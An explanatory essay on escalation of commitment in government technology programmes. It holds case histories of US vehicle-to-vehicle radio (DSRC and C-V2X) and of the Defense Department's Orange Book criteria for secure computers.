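Most of this evidence comes from students, but Dunegan, Barton and Duchon, in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, tested two pieces of advice in a working organisation. They found conditional support for giving later decisions to someone who hadn't made the first one, but none for trying to reduce escalation by lowering the risk of project failure. Schultze and Schulz-Hardt studied changes of responsibility again in 2022, and FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, part of a database of replications, classifies their results as mixed.

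These remedies can also make people give up too soon. In the switching example, a good target for the new method would be a score of at least 8 in the second year, which would test whether it was improving, rather than an immediate match with the old method's score. People also carry lessons from one project to the next. In experiments with innovation managers, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester found that having persisted too long with a bad project affected later escalation differently from having abandoned a good one too early. An agency's last mistake may therefore influence how it treats its next programme, whatever that programme's merits.

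### New managers and bad loans

If responsibility causes escalation, new managers should be quicker to recognise their predecessors' failures. Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997) tested this in *Escalation at the Credit Window*, using nine years of records from 132 California banks. A bank can recognise a bad loan by setting money aside for the expected loss, and later by writing the loan off. Banks whose senior managers had changed went on to do more of both.

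This evidence is valuable because the decisions were real and the sums large, but nobody assigned managers to banks at random. The old managers may have lost their jobs because of bad loans, in which case the losses would have surfaced even without new managers. New managers also have a selfish reason to declare losses early, since they can blame their predecessors and make their own later results look better. Either explanation could account for the finding without any psychological attachment to old decisions.

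A write-off does not prove that the old managers were wrong to wait, because some troubled borrowers recover. Likewise, when new officials drop an agency's approach, that does not prove the approach was wrong. The officials who dropped the automatic crash protection requirement in 1981 had no stake in the old rule, but the agency's own figures supported it.

### How far this applies to safety agencies

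Students in these experiments decided alone, while an agency's decisions pass through committees, lawyers and political appointees. Sharing responsibility might weaken any personal need to justify past decisions. But the staff who developed a method often stay after the director who approved it has left, and they usually write the next director's briefing. A new director may not reassess the method if all the advice comes from the same people.

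Legislators, who set agencies' budgets, also use sunk-cost arguments openly. When Congress reviewed funding for a canal project in 1981, Senator Denton said that stopping after already spending $1.1 billion would be "an unconscionable mishandling of taxpayers' dollars." Arkes and Blumer note that the project's supporters may have had other motives but evidently expected this argument to persuade people.

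Staw's students could move money freely from one division to the other, but an agency that ends a programme may lose the money to another department. Its officials may therefore be choosing between a weak programme and nothing, which could keep the programme funded even if none of them is escalating their commitment to it. In that case, letting the agency keep the money for a better method would help more than any change in how its officials think.

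Safety agencies differ most from the experiments in the results that people see. Staw gave his students yearly profit figures, but a safety agency tries to prevent harm, and prevented harm can't be observed directly. Accidents may be rare, and many things besides the agency's method affect them. Supporters of a failing method can say that matters would have been worse without it, and critics of a good one can say that nothing would have happened anyway. This makes stopping points harder to set. ARPA-E, a US agency that funds energy technology, can set cost or efficiency targets for a project, but a safety agency may have to create its own measure, for example by planting known faults in products and counting how many each test finds.

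## Case history: vehicle-to-vehicle radio in the United States

For more than twenty years the US Department of Transportation (DOT) has funded work on a radio that lets cars warn each other of an approaching crash, but hardly any American cars have one. The history combines several of the problems above. The radio becomes more useful as more cars have it, government and industry spent heavily on it, and a rival technology appeared just as regulators proposed to require the original. Two federal agencies also disagreed about whether to continue with it.

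### How the radio works

About ten times a second, an equipped car broadcasts its size, position, speed, direction and whether it is braking. Equipped cars within about 300 metres receive the message and warn their drivers if a collision looks likely. This description comes from *Connected Vehicles* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The radio's main attraction is that it works in fog and around corners, so a driver can be warned that a car hidden from view further up the road is braking hard. Traffic lights and other roadside equipment can also carry radios, for example to tell drivers how long a green light will last.

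The radios need a shared protocol, and there are two. The original, dedicated short-range communications (DSRC), is a relative of Wi-Fi. Cellular vehicle-to-everything (C-V2X), which emerged in 2017, uses mobile-phone technology but lets cars exchange messages directly, without a phone mast. Both can carry the same safety messages, but DSRC and C-V2X radios can't communicate with each other.

The two protocols also differ in backward compatibility. Engineers designed DSRC so that old radios would still work with new ones. C-V2X follows the generations of mobile phone technology, and some of the people GAO interviewed doubted that current 4G devices would work with future 5G ones. Compatibility matters more for cars than for phones, because people keep cars much longer.

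### From the first frequencies to a proposed mandate

In January 1995 a driver slowed down in dense fog on an Arkansas motorway, and a nine-vehicle pile-up killed five people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends changes but can't make rules. After the crash, it asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates civilian use of radio, to set aside frequencies for collision warnings. NTSB board member Michael Graham described the crash and the request in a speech, *US Department of Transportation’s Vehicle-To-Everything (V2x) Communications Summit* (2022). In 1999 the FCC reserved a band 75 megahertz (MHz) wide for dedicated short-range communications (DSRC). A wider band can carry more messages at once.

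Carmakers couldn't use the band for another nine years. The FCC delayed the detailed rules until 2003 so that DOT and the industry could do the research needed to write them. The transport industry then had to reach an agreement with satellite companies that already used these frequencies, which took until 2008.

In 2011 and 2012, DOT and a group of carmakers let about 100 drivers try the radio at each of six sites, and about 90% said they would be willing to have one in their own car. From 2012 to 2014, DOT paid for a larger trial in Ann Arbor, Michigan, with 2,800 cars, trucks and buses and 24 roadside units. According to Graham, the radio warned the driver in all of the nearly 400 situations that could have led to a rear-end crash.

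The Ann Arbor result is good evidence that the radio works when both vehicles have one, but weaker evidence about safety. A system that never misses a danger may still give false alarms, which drivers learn to ignore, and a warning prevents a crash only if the driver reacts in time.

In 2014 NHTSA, which is part of DOT, announced that it was considering a mandate. It estimated that the radio could prevent about half a million crashes and save more than 1,000 lives a year once 90% of passenger vehicles and 80% of traffic lights had it. Supporters more often quote another DOT figure, that the radio could help avert about 80% of crashes in which the driver is not impaired. Graham says it "could address up to 80%" of them, which is an upper limit rather than a forecast.

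By 2015 DOT had a plan for nationwide use of the radio by 2040. NHTSA would require it in new cars, and the Federal Highway Administration would advise states on roadside equipment. DOT spent more than $45 million on trials in Wyoming, New York City and Tampa between 2015 and 2021. On 12 January 2017 NHTSA formally proposed Standard 150, which would have required the radio in all new cars and other light vehicles.

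DOT estimated in March 2020 that the country had invested more than $2.7 billion in these technologies. About $804 million of that was direct federal spending on research and testing, or roughly $38 million a year since 1999.

### A choice of technology that was hardly a choice

NHTSA's 2017 proposal allowed carmakers to use something other than DSRC if it met certain performance and compatibility standards. But as NHTSA later explained in a Federal Register notice, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; V2V Communications* (2023), any other radio would have had to exchange messages with DSRC radios, and it had based all the technical requirements on DSRC. A car with only C-V2X would therefore not have complied, so a carmaker that preferred C-V2X would in practice have had to fit both. The proposal looked partly performance-based, but it would have worked much like a prescriptive rule.

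NHTSA had a sound reason for insisting on compatibility. If every car had a radio but half used DSRC and half used C-V2X, cars could exchange messages in only 50% of their encounters, compared with all of them under a single protocol.

As in Arthur's driving example, everyone gains from a common choice. But a better protocol developed later has to work with the old one or replace it everywhere. A performance-based rule has the same problem if it requires communication with equipment already on the road.

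### The adoption arithmetic

Vehicle-to-vehicle radio can help prevent a crash between two cars only if both have it. If a share *p* of cars have radios and cars meet at random, both cars have one in a share *p*² of encounters. Equipping 10% of cars covers 1% of encounters, and equipping 50% covers 25%. Covering half of all encounters requires equipping about 71% of cars.

For an individual buyer, the share of encounters in which both cars have radios is *p*, the share of cars equipped, because the buyer already has one of the two radios. The first buyer gets no warnings from other cars. Someone who buys when 10% of cars are equipped can receive warnings in a tenth of encounters. Each purchase also benefits everyone who bought earlier, at no charge to them. A carmaker therefore has little reason to go first, which is the best argument for a mandate.

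Even a mandate works slowly because it applies only to new cars. GAO gives the average life of an American vehicle as about 12 years, but that is the average age of vehicles in use, and cars last longer than that. One carmaker told GAO its vehicles last 15 to 20 years. The table shows how long a mandate would take to work if owners replaced the same number of cars every year.

| Share of cars equipped | Encounters covered | Years needed if cars last 12 years | Years needed if cars last 20 years |
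|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1.2 | 2 |
| 50% | 25% | 6 | 10 |
| 70% | 49% | 8.4 | 14 |
| 90% | 81% | 10.8 | 18 |

NHTSA expected carmakers to produce 16 million equipped vehicles a year from 2023 if it adopted the standard. On these assumptions, the United States would have reached 90% between about 2034 and 2041, so DOT's 2040 target was reasonable. But the plan depended on everyone keeping the same protocol for up to two decades, while mobile phones went through several generations.

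Voluntary adoption would have achieved very little in the early years. General Motors, the only carmaker to go beyond testing in the United States, built about 25,000 Cadillacs with DSRC between 2017 and 2019. Assuming sales of 16 million vehicles a year and a 12-year life, 192 million vehicles would be on the road, and both vehicles would be these Cadillacs in about one encounter in 60 million. In 2020 a carmakers' association offered to put 5 million radios on the road by 2025. Both vehicles would then have had radios in about one encounter in 1,500.

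Cars tend to meet other cars from the same area, so concentrating radios in one place raises coverage a little. If 10% of the country's cars have radios but all of them are in one half of the country, they make up 20% of the cars there. Both cars then have radios in 4% of encounters in that half and 2% nationally, twice as many as if the radios were spread evenly. Concentrating vehicles in one city, as DOT did in Ann Arbor, is therefore a good way to test the radio, but it also makes the radio look more useful than it would be to an early buyer elsewhere.

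Roadside equipment avoids much of the problem because a public agency can install it without waiting for drivers. In Utah, late buses can send traffic lights a request for a longer green, and GAO reports that this raised their reliability from 88% to 94%. Another transport agency collected reports of ice from its own equipped vehicles and displayed them on road signs, where every driver could read them. Most American investment has gone into roadside equipment for uses like these. These uses are worthwhile, but they don't provide the vehicle-to-vehicle warnings that NHTSA wanted to require.

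### Sensors that help the first buyer

Automatic emergency braking uses a car's own sensors to detect a hazard ahead, and brakes if the driver doesn't. In a rear-end crash only the car behind needs it, so equipping 10% of cars covers about 10% of potential rear-end crashes, compared with 1% for the radio, which both cars need.

In 1995, the same year it asked for radio frequencies, the NTSB first recommended forward collision warning, which alerts the driver but does not brake. In 2015 it recommended that manufacturers fit both collision warning and automatic braking as standard. According to NTSB's *Related and Supported Technologies*, passenger-car makers agreed five months later to do so by 2022. In 2024 NHTSA published a rule requiring automatic braking in all new light vehicles from September 2029. By the time the rule was published, the carmakers' agreement had already put automatic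 braking in many new cars. Such an agreement would have been far harder to arrange for vehicle-to-vehicle radio, which gave its first buyers no benefit.

Under these conditions, a better technology can prevent fewer crashes than a worse one for years. Suppose, for illustration, that the radio prevents 80% of crashes when both cars have it, and that sensors, which work even if the other car has none, prevent 40%. With 10% of cars equipped, the radio prevents 0.8% of all crashes and sensors prevent 4%. At 50%, each prevents 20%. At 90%, the radio prevents about 65% and sensors 36%. Under a mandate, the radio would prevent fewer crashes than sensors for the first six to ten years.

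The case for vehicle-to-vehicle radio weakens once most cars have sensors, because its added benefit is then limited to preventing crashes that the sensors would have missed. The radio still needs the same frequencies and roadside equipment.

### How the plan fell apart

In 2013 the FCC asked for public comment on letting Wi-Fi devices share the band. It had not made a final decision when NHTSA proposed its mandate in 2017, and NHTSA's proposal discussed the possibility of sharing. In 2019 Toyota paused its plans for DSRC, citing possible interference from Wi-Fi and a possible loss of frequencies. General Motors also stopped production because of uncertainty about the band. The 2020 offer of 5 million radios depended on the FCC keeping all 75 MHz for transport.

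On 18 November 2020 the FCC gave 45 MHz to Wi-Fi and similar devices. It kept 30 MHz for transport and required users of that part to switch to C-V2X. The FCC's *Use of the 5.850-5.925 GHz Band* (2024) restates the main reasons: the services the FCC had expected in 1999 had not appeared in twenty years, other technologies already provided or could provide the same safety features, and faster Wi-Fi would bring large public benefits.

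The FCC valued the benefits of extra Wi-Fi at about $17.2 billion for 2023 to 2025. DOT replied that the FCC had not properly counted the radio's future benefits, which DOT estimated at more than $800 billion. The FCC rejected some of DOT's figures because they covered the harm from car crashes in general, not the harm from reducing the band. GAO did not assess either calculation. DOT's estimate depends on most cars having the radio, which had not happened in two decades with the full 75 MHz.

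Transport groups sued, and in August 2022 a federal appeals court ruled that the FCC had acted within its powers and had explained its decision adequately. The ruling was about legality, so it doesn't establish that the FCC was right about safety.

NHTSA withdrew its proposed mandate on 20 November 2023, citing the arrival of C-V2X and the changes to the band. A short notice was enough because the mandate had never become a final rule. NHTSA still believed the technology held "tremendous promise", but said it would need significant further analysis before deciding whether any standard was appropriate.

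A year later the FCC unanimously adopted final rules for C-V2X and gave DSRC users two years to stop. The FCC called DSRC "dated technology" in its press release, quoted in Inside Global Tech's *FCC Adopts Rules Facilitating the Transition to C-V2X Technology* (2024).

### Was DSRC overtaken?

People who call this history a case of lock-in may mean that DOT backed the wrong protocol or that it backed the wrong idea, and each claim needs its own evidence.

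DOT can't have been locked into DSRC before 2017, because there was no C-V2X to switch to. Most of the $804 million was spent before then, so that spending isn't evidence of lock-in. Any lock-in to the protocol must have occurred between 2017 and the FCC's decision in 2020.

By then, many carmakers and technology associations favoured C-V2X, FCC officials told GAO. The FCC expected it to develop faster and to reduce costs by using existing phone networks. But of the 23 transport organisations GAO interviewed, including carmakers, suppliers and state agencies, only three saw long-term advantages in C-V2X, and nine were neutral. Sixteen worried about the immediate effects of switching. The sample isn't representative, but these organisations knew the equipment well. One state agency ordered 750 C-V2X units, mostly in 2021, and had received 279 by June 2022.

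DOT was probably right when it objected in 2020 that nobody had tested C-V2X adequately. DOT uses a five-phase scale to track a technology from early research to nationwide use. In November 2020, it placed DSRC in phase 5. In September 2022, it was still doing phase 2 research on C-V2X, mainly basic tests of the radios' performance and of interference.

DOT's scale was also a weak measure of progress because it tracked what DOT and its partners had done, such as finishing trials and publishing guidance. DSRC had reached phase 5 when the only American carmaker to sell it had stopped after building 25,000 cars with it. Measured by the share of cars with a working radio, DSRC had made almost no progress.

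DSRC is now obsolete in the United States, largely because the FCC made it so. No evidence from 2020 showed that C-V2X prevented more crashes. A fair verdict is that C-V2X was a plausible successor that might have been better in the long run, and that DOT had respectable reasons to wait for tests. DOT cited its $2.7 billion estimate in comments opposing the FCC's plan, which sounds like a sunk-cost argument, but it also pointed to future costs. Officials later told GAO that they had to repeat much of the earlier research, and the University of Michigan estimated that converting Ann Arbor's vehicles and roadside units would cost at least $14 million and take two years.

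The FCC tried not to repeat the mistake of fixing a technology too early. Its 2024 rules require C-V2X but don't specify a version. T-Mobile had argued that naming one would quickly make the rules outdated. Autotalks, which took part in the FCC's consultation, warned that three successive versions couldn't communicate with each other and wanted the FCC to specify which ones to use. The FCC said it expected the industry to keep all equipment compatible. If the industry doesn't, a fleet split between two versions will lose coverage, just as one split between DSRC and C-V2X would have.

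### Was the whole idea overtaken?

The claim that sensors made the radio unnecessary is strongest for rear-end crashes. A car's own sensors can usually detect the vehicle in front, and they protect even the first buyer because they don't depend on other cars having the same equipment.

Automatic braking is weakest where something blocks the view. In 2012 a school bus in Chesterfield, New Jersey, pulled out from a stop sign in front of a dump truck its driver hadn't seen. The truck hit the bus, killing one person. After that crash the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require vehicle-to-vehicle radio on all new highway vehicles. In 2016 a Tesla with automatic braking drove into the side of a truck crossing its path in Florida. In 2020 three trucks with automatic braking, and then a car, hit an overturned coach on a dark bend in Pennsylvania. The NTSB concluded that the trucks' systems probably couldn't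 handle the circumstances of their impacts.

These investigations show that sensors have gaps a radio might fill, but not how often it would. The NTSB chose the cases after the crashes, and in each one both vehicles would have needed a radio. If 10% of vehicles had carried radios in 2012, the chance that both the bus and the dump truck had one would have been about 1%. Sensors have improved since these crashes, but no improvement will let a camera detect a vehicle hidden behind a building.

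ITS America, a transport industry association, set up a working group to estimate which uses of the radio would fit in the 30 MHz that remained after the 2020 cut. The group thought forward collision warnings would fit, but left-turn assistance and some pedestrian warnings probably wouldn't. Left-turn assistance warns a driver about an oncoming car that is out of sight. If the group was right, the cut weakened the radio's position, because it left room for a warning that sensors can already provide but not for one that they can't. The FCC disagreed, and said carmakers could provide the same safety in 30 MHz by using it more efficiently.

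Sensors now do much, but not all, of what the radio was meant to do. DOT could have known this by 2015, since carmakers were about to make automatic braking standard without a mandate. In a careful review, DOT would have estimated how many crashes the radio could prevent among cars that already had automatic braking, and it might then have concentrated on junctions, buses and emergency vehicles. Continuing some research was still reasonable, but the case for requiring the radio in every car had weakened.

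### Europe and China

Europe's experience suggests that the FCC's decisions were not the main obstacle. Governments there protected the band, yet the radio has done only somewhat better. Volkswagen began fitting DSRC to the Golf in 2019, without a mandate, which shows that a large carmaker can start on its own. It told GAO that it made about 500,000 of the cars a year, or more than 2 million by 2022. But even if the Golfs shared the road with only 100 million other cars, well below the real number, both cars would be Golfs in only about 0.04% of encounters.

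China is a better test of whether the protocol was the problem, because it chose C-V2X. In 2020 its government planned to have the radio in half of all new vehicles by 2025. In the first half of 2026 carmakers sold 344,000 cars with factory-fitted C-V2X, only 4.03% of the market. These figures come from *未来车辆将被强制安装C-V2X？* (范, 2026), a report for China's National Business Daily. China had more than 11,000 roadside units by early 2026. An executive at a company that sells the radios told the newspaper that some carmakers thought a large screen was more likely to sell cars than the radio was.

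So a country with strong official support and the newer protocol also had trouble persuading carmakers to be the first to install the radios. This suggests that the same problem would have slowed the American programme even if the FCC had never changed the rules for the band.

Governments elsewhere have concluded, as NHTSA did in 2014, that the radio needs a mandate. China published a draft standard in July 2026 that would require C-V2X in new commercial buses and trucks 25 months after it takes effect. 范 cites an unnamed industry source who says work has begun on a wider mandate. India plans to require C-V2X in all new vehicles, including motorcycles, from October 2028. Europe once supported only DSRC but now allows either protocol, and Volkswagen is among the carmakers that have chosen C-V2X for the future.

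### Who caused the failure?

When the FCC said in 2020 that hardly anyone was using DSRC, DOT officials replied that a major reason was the FCC's own request for comments in 2013, which made carmakers doubt that they would keep the band. Of the 23 transport organisations that GAO questioned, 20 agreed that past actions by both the FCC and DOT had helped to limit investment. They mentioned the 2013 request and the conflict between NHTSA's proposal to require DSRC and the FCC's later move to C-V2X.

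The NTSB has also blamed both, with varying emphasis. It says it decided to take further action in 2022 because of a "lack of appropriate response" by NHTSA and DOT and because of the FCC's cut. Its chair, Jennifer Homendy, complained of "27 years of inaction", as Traffic Technology Today reported. But another of the board's pages, *Connected-Vehicle Technology (V2X)*, calls regulatory uncertainty the primary reason so few vehicles have the radio.

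The FCC's 2013 request came too late to explain why nobody had sold an equipped car in the previous fourteen years. Writing the rules and negotiating with the satellite companies took nine of those years, and the main trials took much of the rest. Homendy's phrase is too harsh for this period, since DOT was paying for research throughout.

DOT's explanation doesn't fit 2014 very well either. General Motors announced its radio-equipped Cadillacs that September, a year after the FCC raised the idea of sharing the band but soon after NHTSA signalled a mandate. GM evidently cared more about the prospect of a mandate than about the risk of having to share the band.

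The explanation fits 2019 and 2020 much better. At the time, Toyota and General Motors both cited uncertainty about the band as a reason for stopping. Their stated fear came true, though carmakers may also have had other motives, such as saving the cost of a feature that few customers wanted.

NHTSA's role is clearest between January 2017 and November 2020, when it had a proposed mandate and broad support from the organisations that commented on it, but issued no final rule. A final rule might have made the FCC hesitate to change the band. But commenters generally agreed that NHTSA would have to revisit the mandate if the FCC did change it, so NHTSA had some reason to wait. The FCC then cited the lack of deployment as a reason to take the frequencies.

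Lock-in explains less of DOT's long support for DSRC than it might seem to. NHTSA was also slow with the competing sensor technology, requiring automatic braking in cars 29 years after the NTSB first recommended collision warnings in 1995. This suggests that NHTSA finishes few rules of any kind, which fits its general turn from rulemaking to recalls. Lock-in better explains the research programme, which kept the same aim for two decades while sensors took over some of what DSRC was meant to do.

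It is also possible that the FCC abandoned DSRC too early. If most cars would eventually have carried it, the decision led to deaths that DSRC would have prevented. Nobody can check this, and judging by the adoption arithmetic, those benefits were probably at least a decade away. The strongest evidence that the FCC acted too early is that DOT had a tested system and had to start again with an untested one.

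### Where deployment stands in late 2026

All DSRC roadside units lose their authorisation after 14 December 2026 (FCC, 2025). This is later than people expected. In a 2021 presentation, *Agency Insights into FCC Ruling*, Blaine Leonard, an engineer at Utah's transport department, told colleagues that DSRC would probably end in mid-2024 (Leonard, 2021). For several years, states had to decide whether to maintain equipment they knew they would have to replace, while the rules for its replacement were unfinished.

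Radios already in cars are harder to deal with. Utah told the FCC that it couldn't switch off its in-car radios remotely and would replace them by hand. The FCC chose to be flexible about in-car units because it expected few to remain in use and thought they were unlikely to cause much interference. Any Cadillacs that still have working DSRC radios will soon have no licensed roadside units to communicate with.

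States are replacing their roadside equipment. On a 28-mile stretch of motorway near Nashville, 125 of the 150 units still used DSRC. USDOT's *Replacing DSRC Roadside Units With C-V2X Units* (2025) puts the cost of upgrading them at about $1.8 million, or roughly $14,400 each. A project summary by California's transport department, Caltrans (2026), shows that the state was also converting units in 2026.

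DOT published a national plan for C-V2X in August 2024, and its main programme is now a $60 million set of projects in Arizona, Texas and Utah. To get money for the next phase, the projects must show DOT that their systems work safely and as designed. Texas and Utah held their demonstrations in July and August 2026, and Arizona planned its own for later in the year, according to USDOT's *V2X Accelerator Reaches Critical Milestone*. During the Texas demonstration, heavy rain made the traffic lights hard to see, but drivers still received the signal status by radio. This is DOT's own account of a programme it funds, but a radio should do better than a camera in those conditions.

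The Arizona project also shows a change of aim. RCR Wireless' *DoT releases national V2X plan* reports that it is meant to connect 750 roadside units, some of them virtual, to about 400 buses, emergency vehicles and freight trucks. Ann Arbor had 24 roadside units for 2,800 vehicles. The new design can help an ambulance through a junction even if no private car has a radio, so it doesn't depend on *p*². No federal mandate supports the original goal of ordinary cars warning each other, and the projects DOT is funding still have to show that they are ready.

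## Case history: the Orange Book and certified secure computers

The US Department of Defense also tried to get a safety technology into commercial products, and unlike the road-safety regulator, it could buy those products itself. In 1983 it published criteria for rating the security of computers, called the Orange Book after the colour of the cover. Officials expected manufacturers to compete to build machines that could protect military secrets, but few did. The agency in charge lowered its aim within about four years, but the US government took about thirty years to give up on broad evaluation of whole operating systems.

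### Secrets on a shared computer

In the early 1960s, defence agencies kept their computers in locked vaults and ran one job at a time. Time-sharing then let many people use the same machine at once, from terminals in different buildings. By 1970 the Air Force's Military Airlift Command wanted to use time-sharing to plan all its flights on the same computers. Most of the flights were unclassified but a few were secret, and staff without security clearance would also use the computers. Steven Lipner, who worked on the problem from 1970 and later managed a secure-computer project for a manufacturer, gives this example in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*.

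An expert panel under the computer scientist Willis Ware concluded in 1970 that existing technology couldn't make shared computers secure. A second panel, under the consultant James Anderson, reported in 1972 that every team hired to break into an existing system had succeeded. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) reports that Anderson's panel thought the lack of secure shared computers was costing the Air Force $100 million a year. The panel proposed an $8 million research programme.

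### The reference monitor

The panel based its programme on the reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to access data. Programs must not be able to bypass or tamper with it, and it must be small and simple enough to analyse and test completely. The software that implements it is called a security kernel. If the kernel is correct, mistakes elsewhere in the operating system can't expose secrets.

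A reference monitor needs rules to enforce. Under discretionary access control, the owner of a file decides who may read it. This gives little protection against a Trojan horse, a program that does something useful while secretly doing harm. Suppose an officer with Secret clearance runs a borrowed program that copies a Secret file into an unclassified one. The system allows this because the officer may open both files.

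Mandatory access control prevents it with rules that users can't override. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula wrote the best-known version in the 1970s. Number the levels from 0 for Unclassified to 3 for Top Secret. The two main rules are:

- A user or program with clearance *c* may read a file at level *f* only if *c* ≥ *f*.
- A program that has access to read a file at level *r* may write to a file at level *w* only if *w* ≥ *r*.

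The second rule stops the Trojan horse, because the Secret file is at level 2 and the unclassified one is at level 0.

Real systems needed exceptions. A program that manages a shared printer has to read Top Secret documents and also write to the queue for unclassified ones, which breaks the second rule. Designers therefore had to trust some programs outside the kernel, and each of these also needed checking.

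Programs could also leak information without opening a forbidden file, by using a covert channel. Most shared systems stop anyone from changing a file while someone else is reading it. A Top Secret program can therefore send a 1 by reading an unclassified file, or a 0 by leaving it alone. An uncleared program receives the message by repeatedly trying to change the file. At ten signals a second, sending a page of 2,000 characters would take about 27 minutes. Designers found that they could slow these channels, but couldn't remove them all without making the computer much worse for legitimate users.

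### The classes, and who would pay for them

By the late 1970s, manufacturers saw little commercial demand for secure systems, and the government thought it couldn't afford to develop its own. *New vistas on info-system security* (Ware, 1997) describes the deal they made in late 1980, under which manufacturers would pay to develop secure operating systems and the government would evaluate them free of charge. A new centre at the National Security Agency (NSA), later named the National Computer Security Center, wrote the criteria and ran the evaluations.

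The Orange Book had seven classes, each adding requirements to those of the class below. The table lists the main additions and Lipner's counts of completed evaluations, which include repeat evaluations of the same product.

| Class | Main addition | Evaluations, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| D | None; for products that failed to reach a higher class | Not counted |
| C1 | Users log in and control access to their files | 1 |
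| C2 | The system records what each person does | 32 |
| B1 | Security labels and mandatory access control | 28 |
| B2 | A stated security model and a search for covert channels | 6 |
| B3 | A kernel that meets the reference-monitor requirements | 5 |
| A1 | Mathematical proof that the design follows the model | 4 |

The classes combined security features with assurance, the evidence that the features work. Roger Schell, the Air Force officer who had commissioned Anderson's panel and was now the centre's deputy director, wanted a single scale because procurement officers weren't qualified to compare technical designs. With one, they could ask for a B2 machine. Marvin Schaefer, who became the centre's chief scientist in 1982 and helped write the criteria, recalls in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that this argument settled the matter.

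Even A1 required proof only of the design, so programmers could still make mistakes when writing the code. Drafts had included a class A2 for proof of the code itself, but the final version omitted it as beyond the state of the art. Specialists using one leading system in the early 1980s could verify perhaps two to six lines of code a day. At that rate, a kernel of 10,000 lines would have taken one person 8 to 23 years. Robert Boyer and J. Strother Moore, who built automated provers, called proof of the design alone a "travesty of mathematical proof". Peter Neumann, who had worked on a secure operating system, replied that proving the code was pointless if the design was wrong, and that manufacturers would be several versions ahead by the time anyone finished the proof.

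The centre expected manufacturers to have their existing products rated C2, quickly add labels to reach B1, and then start the real work on B2 and above. Its staff called B1 "training wheels". They also assumed that ordinary businesses would want mandatory access control, although Ware says almost nobody from business or civilian government attended the workshops that led to the criteria.

### Few sellers and few buyers

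By 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems had passed at B2 or above: Multics, a time-sharing system from the 1960s, and SCOMP, a secure minicomputer that Honeywell developed from an Air Force project. A secure local network had also reached B2. The centre had completed 20 evaluations in seven years, 12 of them at C2.

Manufacturers that sought higher ratings mostly lost money. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 of the original SCOMPs. When it planned a new version, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5% over B3, so it dropped the proof that A1 required. IBM built a B2 version of the Xenix operating system for personal computers, then gave it to a security consultancy.

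The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) came close to selling an A1 system for its VAX computers. It had a working prototype in 1984, but full trials with customers didn't begin until late 1989. By then the hardware was old, many customers had moved from shared computers to workstations, and the system couldn't connect to an Ethernet network, which disappointed potential users. Lipner, who managed the group, cancelled it in 1990 because he thought too few people would buy it, though some of his colleagues disagreed.

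MacKenzie and Pottinger describe a vicious circle in which extra security work and evaluation made a product expensive and late, so customers bought something newer and less secure. Low sales then raised the price of each secure machine further. Export controls also reduced sales, even to close allies.

The government could have encouraged manufacturers to build secure machines by buying them in quantity, but it was an unreliable customer. Agencies asked for strong security in their tenders and then waived or weakened the requirement. Schaefer remembers a procurement officer who refused to let the Air Force specify B2 because only Multics qualified, which the officer considered anticompetitive. Manufacturers therefore had little reason to be first to reach a class. Other buyers demanded A1 for systems on which every user had clearance and B1 would have been enough. Schaefer also couldn't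 persuade the centre's director, or most of its office chiefs, to use the products the centre had rated.

In 1987 a government committee told agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems, under the slogan "C2 by '92". The policy did get manufacturers to submit more products. The centre completed 56 evaluations from 1991 to 1998, including 17 in 1994. Twelve of the 56 were at B2 or above, but these included several versions of SCOMP and Xenix, and Lipner knows of no new projects aimed at that level.

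The retreat to C2 is hard to describe as lock-in. The centre's leaders had built their careers on mandatory access control, yet they turned to a more modest goal only four years after publishing the criteria. Poor sales were one reason. Another was that naval researchers had found a system following Bell and LaPadula's rules almost unusable for email at several levels of secrecy. Some of this difficulty was foreseeable in 1983. Pentagon staff had used an earlier system called ADEPT-50, which automatically gave each new file the highest classification of anything the user had opened in that session. Schaefer, who helped them with it in the late 1960s, says they kept creating files that other people, and sometimes they themselves, couldn't open.

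### How evaluation became slower

The centre was much less flexible about how it evaluated products. The Orange Book was written by people who had worked together for years and thought its terms were clear. The people who applied it were often recent graduates, and manufacturers complained that these evaluators knew less than the developers whose work they were judging.

The criteria required control over access to "named objects", and evaluators had to decide whether a channel between two running programs counted as a named object. One manufacturer had set aside a whole computer for administration, and no ordinary user or untrusted program could reach it. The evaluators still required the usual barrier inside that computer to protect the security software.

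The evaluators treated each decision on how to interpret the Orange Book as a precedent, like case law. A decision could take weeks, months or even years, and a manufacturer that guessed wrongly might have to redesign its product. Schaefer says these interpretations always seemed to add requirements, a pattern people called "criteria creep". By the mid-1980s, evaluators wanted detailed design documents for C2 and B1 products, though the Orange Book asked for little at those levels. Manufacturers hired people to write documents for the evaluators, and their own programmers didn't use them.

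The evaluators had a reasonable motive, since they couldn't judge a system they didn't understand. But *Musings on a Book of Orange* (Faigin, 2013) points out that documents written afterwards don't improve a design.

The centre knew that some of its criteria were flawed. After August 1983 its managers refused to correct them in light of experience, because they were seeking agreement across the Defense Department to make the book an official standard. They got that agreement in December 1985. Schaefer calls defending criteria he knew to be flawed "a painful and bitter pill". This is good evidence that commitment delayed a correction, although he wrote it many years later and memories of these events differ. IBM's RACF, for instance, had served as an example of C2 but received only C1. Lipner remembers the reason being that it didn't clear old data from reused storage, whereas Schaefer remembers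 it being that customers could switch off its record of users' actions.

Keeping the text fixed also gave manufacturers the firm design criteria they had asked for. The centre could have corrected the text and still kept that benefit by making changes on an announced schedule, as planned adaptation requires.

### Networks and personal computers

The Orange Book dealt with a single large computer that many people shared, and said little about connected machines. Yet in 1972 Anderson's panel had foreseen that processors would become almost free, so that each user could have one. It also foresaw that people would still need secure systems, because they would share data between machines.

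In 1987 the centre published a volume on networks, the Red Book. According to Ware, most of it dealt with older networks built around mainframes, and only an appendix covered the kind that became the internet. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) reported that no computer the centre had rated included network software in the evaluated version. Connecting one to a network therefore invalidated its rating. As late as 1996, the C2 rating of Microsoft's Windows NT applied only to machines with no network connection and with their floppy drives disabled.

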